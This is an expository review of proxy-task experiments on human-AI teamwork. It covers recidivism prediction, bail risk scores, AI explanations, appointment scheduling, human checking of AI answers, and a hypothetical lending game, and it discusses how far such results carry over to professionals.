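In the best-known proxy study in criminal justice, Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge, and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years and were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, the commercial tool in the *Loomis* case. This result makes it hard to see why a court should pay for COMPAS, since untrained people were nearly as accurate.

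Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that Dressel and Farid's design had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants were told after each prediction whether they had been right. Almost half of the defendants had reoffended, so people's natural guess about the base rate wasn't far off. The descriptions of defendants also contained little except strong predictors.

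Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people and varied these features. They randomly chose who would receive feedback, and used four sets of cases with different rates of reoffending. These are the shares of correct predictions for the Florida defendants:

| Outcome | Share with that outcome | Lay people, no feedback | Lay people, feedback | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% |
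| Rearrest for a violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% |

The original result held up on the original question but not when the outcome was rare. Participants without feedback greatly overestimated how many people would be violent, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the true rate. Feedback improved accuracy by 23 points on violent crime but only 2 points on rearrest in general, so it helped mainly where people's starting assumptions were wrong.

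Predicting that nobody would be rearrested for violence would have scored the same 89%, so Lin and colleagues also tested how well people and tools ranked defendants by risk. They used records from two other places and showed some participants ten more facts about each defendant, including work and drug use. In one of these datasets, 9% of the people went back to prison. The half that participants rated as riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R risk tool contained 74%, and the riskiest half according to a simple statistical model contained 80%.

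The additional facts barely improved people's rankings, but they did improve the statistical model's. Extra information helps people only if they can tell how much each fact matters. The New York bail study raised the same doubt about whether judges benefit from information the tool lacks.

Judges rarely find out how their decisions turned out, so their working conditions are more like the harder versions of this experiment. A proxy task that gives immediate feedback on every case therefore probably makes unaided judges look better than they are. The experiment also included only relevant facts, whereas real files contain many irrelevant ones. These might distract people further, or judges might have learned to ignore them.

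Participants never saw the tool's score, so these experiments compare human alone with AI alone and can't show whether the two are complementary.

### Lay people with a risk score

Ben Green, the critic of human oversight policies, and Yiling Chen did show participants a score, and asked them to estimate, in steps of ten percentage points, how likely a defendant was to commit a crime or miss court if released before trial. Buçinca and colleagues cite several of their findings. Participants brought their own bias to the decisions even with the tool's support. The more confident they were in their performance, the worse they tended to do. Among several ways of presenting the advice, participants did best when they had to make their own forecast before seeing the tool's.

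The finding about confidence suggests that questionnaires can be a misleading way to evaluate a tool. If the least accurate users are the most satisfied with their work, a hospital that relies on a staff survey could choose the wrong product.

Green and Chen also ran a version about loans, according to Lai and colleagues. Testing two kinds of decision is an easy way to check whether results carry over. If people misuse a score in the same way for borrowers and for defendants, the mistake probably isn't specific to either, although it could still be specific to online participants.

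### Explanations that make people agree

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an AI's explanations help people notice when it is wrong, as many designers hope. Participants answered questions from the American law school admission test or judged whether beer or book reviews were favourable. The AI was about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either alone, so there was complementarity, but explanations didn't increase it. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

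Earlier experiments had found that explanations helped, but Bansal and colleagues point out that in those studies the AI alone was better than both the human and the team. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, and that explanations raise acceptance of the AI's right answers and of its wrong ones by 10 points each. If the AI is right 80% of the time, people gain 8 points from the right answers and lose 2 from the wrong ones, so they end up 6 points more accurate. If the AI is right 50% of the time, the gain and the loss cancel. In general, when acceptance rises by δ for right and wrong answers alike and the AI is right with probability p, accuracy changes by

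δ × (2p − 1)

An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree with the AI will look useful in any experiment where the AI is accurate enough. Researchers can detect this by reporting separately how often people accept the AI's right answers and its wrong ones.

### The fictional hospital

Some proxy tasks test how to divide work between people and software. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to book patients into appointments at an invented hospital. Each round had 20 patients and ten time slots with two places each. Participants tried to choose times the patients were likely to keep.

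The AI first booked the patients it was most confident about. The participant then had two minutes to book the rest, using a grid that showed how likely each patient was to attend at each time. The researchers varied the number of patients left to the participant from 5 to 20, and an algorithm searched the results for the best number.

On average, the best results came from leaving 18 of the 20 patients to the human. This was better than having either the AI or the human book everyone, so the two were complementary. But the researchers had deliberately given the AI inaccurate estimates and the human better ones. The participants also didn't have to judge anything about a patient, because the grid gave them the probabilities. The hard part was fitting 20 people into the slots before time ran out, and the AI helped by booking two of them.

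Results also varied widely around the average. When the researchers grouped participants by performance, the top 40% did best when they booked all 20 patients themselves, so the AI's help made their results worse. The middle 20% did best when they booked 15. The bottom 40% did best with 18, but mainly because they did poorly however many patients they booked.

A real hospital can't use the number 18, because it depends on the time limit, the grid and the accuracy that the researchers chose for each side. It could use the ideas that an overloaded person may do better with fewer decisions, even if that person is better than the software at each one, and that one division of labour won't suit everybody. Angelova and colleagues found similar differences among real bail judges working with an algorithm.

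### Checking 3,957 answers

The largest recent proxy study, published in October 2026, concerns the supervision of AI systems. Shi and colleagues gave people tasks such as spotting a lie by a chatbot, deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and answering factual questions about different cultures. Three people answered each of the 3,957 items unaided, and the most common answer counted as the human one. Anthropic's Sonnet model answered the same items:

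| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Humans right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Humans wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The AI alone was right 65.3% of the time and the humans 62.5%. Someone who always knew which answer to believe would have reached 78.0%, so the opportunity was 12.7 percentage points over the AI alone. Human and AI mistakes had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two different AI models. Steyvers and colleagues found much the same pattern in a task with noisy pictures, which suggests that people and AI often fail on different cases in more than one kind of task.

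The team then tried two ways of helping the raters. In one, raters saw the AI's three best answers in random order, with reasons. In the other, the AI divided the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater. The total scores barely changed, reaching 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But people became much worse at correcting the AI. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided humans had been right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for those who saw the three answers. With the smaller questions, which came from Google's Gemini model, accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

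This kind of help therefore reduces the opportunity it is meant to exploit. At the lower rate, humans correct Sonnet on only about 7% of all items instead of 12.7%, so even a perfect chooser would reach only about 72%.

Giving people a list that includes the right answer does not always keep them from choosing a wrong one. In one set of deception items, when the AI's top-ranked answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer the AI had ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking. The wrong answers may have convinced people for the same reasons that the AI ranked them first.

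Shi and colleagues also tested rules that choose between the human's answer and the AI's, mostly based on how confident each was. They tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI alone.

The researchers call the comparisons between assisted and unassisted raters observational, so something other than the assistance may explain part of the difference. They also kept only datasets on which their screening AI scored below 70%, because people can't add much to a nearly perfect model. That is a sensible way to study teamwork, but 12.7% is therefore not an estimate of the opportunity in ordinary work. The human answer also came from three people, whereas most patients see one doctor.

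*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier study by many of the same researchers, with a wider gap between people and AI. On the main test, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the participants' majority answer and 43.5% for individuals. Choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence raised the AI's score to 69.3%, a gain so small that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting it. The participants were lay people, and some questions were written to challenge science experts, so doctors working in their own field might have more to contribute.

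In both studies, help worked best where the AI was already right. In the earlier one, showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on items the AI got right, and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, on items it got wrong. Only the later study found that help reduced people's ability to catch the AI's errors.

### When one proxy task fails to predict another

Buçinca and colleagues tested directly whether results carry over between very similar tasks. They showed people 24 pictures of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time and explained its answers by showing either four similar plates with known fat content or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

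In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. Researchers often use this task to test whether an explanation makes a system understandable, and Buçinca and colleagues use the term "proxy task" only for it. In another experiment, 102 people made the decision themselves, with or without the AI's help. Both are low-stakes tasks for lay people.

| | Guessing the AI's answer | Making the decision |
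|---|---|---|
| Explanation most people preferred | Similar plates (62%) | Ingredient list (63%) |
| Explanation most people trusted more | Similar plates (58%) | Ingredient list (65%) |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong: similar plates | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong: ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the guessing game would have concluded that people like the similar plates better and that the two explanations work equally well. But people making decisions preferred the ingredient list, and they caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates. Asking them which explanation they liked would therefore not have helped the designer either.

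Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is effort. People can't guess an AI's answer without studying its explanation, so in that task they prefer the explanation that is easier to use. When they have their own decision to make, they can skip the explanation and accept the advice. A detailed list of ingredients may then only make the AI look competent.

In a small follow-up that supports this, eleven people made the food decisions in person while describing their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the guessing game, possibly because talking made them think harder about the explanations. Asking doctors to think aloud during an evaluation may change their behaviour in the same way.

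Only 65 people in the experiment saw explanations while making decisions, though the researchers repeated both parts and got the same main results. The experiment doesn't show that all proxy tasks mislead. The guessing game had a serious flaw in leaving out the decision itself, and a task that includes one should do better. But the two versions used the same pictures, the same sort of participants and nearly the same explanations. If results can reverse between tasks this similar, we can't assume they will carry over from food pictures to mammograms.

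In the decision task, people were right 46% of the time without the AI and 72% with it, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. The result was augmentation without complementarity, as in many of the experiments with doctors.

### Laboratory and field side by side

Another way to test transfer is to find questions that researchers have studied with both lay people and professionals. There are only a few, and the professionals often worked on recorded cases instead of real ones.

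| Question | Lay people on proxy tasks | Professionals | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people rank risk worse than a formula? | Yes, when files are detailed (Lin and colleagues) | Yes, New York bail judges did | Yes |
| Do people add bias when they use a tool? | Yes (Green and Chen) | Probably, Kentucky judges overrode more often for black defendants with moderate scores | Yes |
| Do explanations help people notice an AI's errors? | No (Bansal and colleagues) | Not clearly, in Jabbour's experiment with clinicians | Yes |
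| Is it better to decide before seeing the advice? | Yes (Green and Chen) | No clear difference overall, in Everett's trial with doctors | No |
| Do people follow the AI too readily? | Often (Shi and colleagues) | Often the opposite | No |

The two kinds of study make a stronger case about bias together than either does alone. Albright's comparison in Kentucky involved real judges and real defendants, but a judge might have overridden the tool because of something in the courtroom that wasn't recorded in the data. An online participant sees only the profile that the researchers supply, so there is no hidden fact to justify treating two groups differently. Green and Chen's experiments show that bias can arise without such a fact, and Albright's comparison shows that unequal overrides occur when people's liberty depends on them. The studies don't show that the two effects are the same size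 or have the same cause.

The disagreement about deciding first may come from the quality of the AI, which was considerably better than the doctors in Everett's trial. Nobody has varied both the AI's quality and the order of advice using the same design for lay people and doctors.

Proxy tasks may not predict how professionals respond to AI advice. The radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and many clinicians in the studies that Campagner and colleagues examined kept wrong answers when the AI was right. Online raters have less reason to hold on to their own answers, because they have no training to defend and earn about the same if they agree with the AI and move on. Lai and colleagues warn that low-stakes tasks may be a bad setting for studying trust, because participants have little to lose by trusting a wrong answer.

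But expertise alone doesn't explain the difference. The inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram experiment followed wrong suggestions very often. Professionals can rely on a tool too much or too little, depending on the tool, their experience and how long they have used it, and a proxy task doesn't show which error will occur at a given hospital.

### What may carry over

The mechanism behind a proxy-task result is more likely to carry over than the size of the effect. For example, people who see an AI's answer might stop using a fact they would otherwise have noticed. Doctors have limited attention too, so a hospital could look for the same problem among its doctors. It could also check whether they overestimate rare outcomes, as people tend to do.

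Proxy tasks can also give useful warnings about interface faults. In Shi and colleagues' study, the system that divided questions into smaller ones had already filled in 96% of the answers for one dataset, so raters mostly reviewed its work instead of contributing their own. A hospital form with the same fault would probably have the same effect, and it is much better to find this out before doctors use the form. Success in a proxy task is weaker evidence, because an interface that works well for lay people who answer one question at a time may fail on a busy ward.

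Absolute levels carry over badly even between similar groups. In *Justice at Risk?*, a set of experiments on whether information about a defendant's risk of reoffending affects verdicts, very similar written descriptions of an assault case led 43% of a group of Flemish people eligible for jury service to convict, against 60% of a group of Dutch students and 74% of a group of Flemish students. Earlier studies with the same case had found rates of 77% among 51 Dutch judges and 82% among another group of Dutch students. The judges' rate was within the range for students, but nobody could have predicted it from any one lay group. The findings about the effect of risk information, however, were consistent across the three new experiments, so a comparison between two conditions may be more stable than the level in either.

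Net benefit carries over worst, because researchers largely choose how often the AI is right, as they do in experiments with planted errors. Shi and colleagues' results show how much it matters. Showing people the AI's three best answers raised their accuracy by 7.3 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 16.1 points where the AI was wrong. If p is the share of items the AI gets right, the overall change in points is

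7.3p − 16.1(1 − p)

At the 65.3% in the study, this is a loss of 0.8 points. If the same people behaved in the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would gain 5 points, and with one that was right half of the time, they would lose more than 4. The headline result could thus be positive or negative without any change in how people use the help. (Even with the 90% AI, the gain would be augmentation, and the AI alone would almost certainly do better.)

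To use a formula like this, a hospital would have to replace 7.3 and 16.1 with figures from its own doctors.

### A lending game in place of bail

Suppose researchers studying bail use a lending game as a proxy task. Players decide whether to lend money to each of 1,000 invented applicants, of whom 250 would default. Lending stands for release without cash, refusal for cash bail, and default for a missed court date. A player loses 2 points for lending to someone who defaults and 1 point for refusing someone who would have repaid. With these penalties, a player should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in three.

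The AI rates each applicant as low-risk or high-risk from income and past debts. It doesn't know whether the applicant has just lost their job, but the player does.

| Applicants | Number | Would default | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, still employed | 650 | 70 | Lend |
| Low-risk, lost job | 50 | 30 | Refuse |
| High-risk, still employed | 250 | 110 | Refuse |
| High-risk, lost job | 50 | 40 | Refuse |

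The AI alone lends to all 700 low-risk applicants and refuses the other 300. It loses 200 points on bad loans and 150 on needless refusals, 350 in total. A player who followed the AI but refused the 50 low-risk applicants without a job would lose 310.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the value of a fact as the difference between the best possible score with it and the best possible score without it. The lost job is therefore worth 40 points on top of the AI's rating. Calculating this before the game starts shows whether the human has anything to contribute. In Guo and colleagues' online experiment, people gained more from an AI when it supplied more of the information their own decisions lacked.

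Forty points is a small margin. If Lin and colleagues' participants are a guide, players will overestimate how many people default. A player who handled all 50 special cases perfectly but refused about 60 of the 650 safest applicants would lose the whole gain.

Players learn whether an applicant would have repaid only if they approve the loan. Someone who always follows the AI therefore never discovers that half of the high-risk applicants would have repaid. The researchers know every outcome, so they can exactly compare all three ways of deciding. They could also give another group full feedback to measure how much the missing outcomes affect what people learn.

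The game copies four features of bail: the bad outcome is fairly uncommon, mistaken refusals stay hidden, the human has a fact that the formula lacks, and the two errors are not equally bad. It leaves out the defendant's presence, the lawyers' arguments, and the chance that a newspaper will report a bad decision. Judges also have to decide for themselves how bad each error is, whereas the game's rules set this for the players. Players lose their own points when they make a mistake, but a judge's mistakes mainly harm other people. The researchers could partly fix that by taking the points from another participant's bonus.

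Because of these omissions, the researchers shouldn't use the game to predict how much a risk score would help a court. They could preregister the narrower prediction that people who see a low-risk rating will be less likely to act on the fact it leaves out. If players without the rating refuse 60% of the low-risk applicants who have lost their jobs, for example, they might predict that players who see it will refuse 50% or fewer.

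A recorded-case experiment could then test the prediction on judges. They would read old bail files in which the risk score is low but the police account contains a serious warning that isn't factored into the score, such as an attempt to leave the state. A random half of the judges would see the score. The researchers wouldn't need to know what the defendants went on to do, because the prediction is only about whether seeing the score changes decisions on the same files.

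If the judges who saw the low score demanded cash about as often as the others, and the confidence interval ruled out a fall of 10 points, the prediction would fail for judges, however strong the effect was in the game. A non-significant result from 20 judges wouldn't be enough. The researchers would need about 56 judges in each group, assuming ten such files per judge and a correlation of 0.05 between the same judge's decisions.
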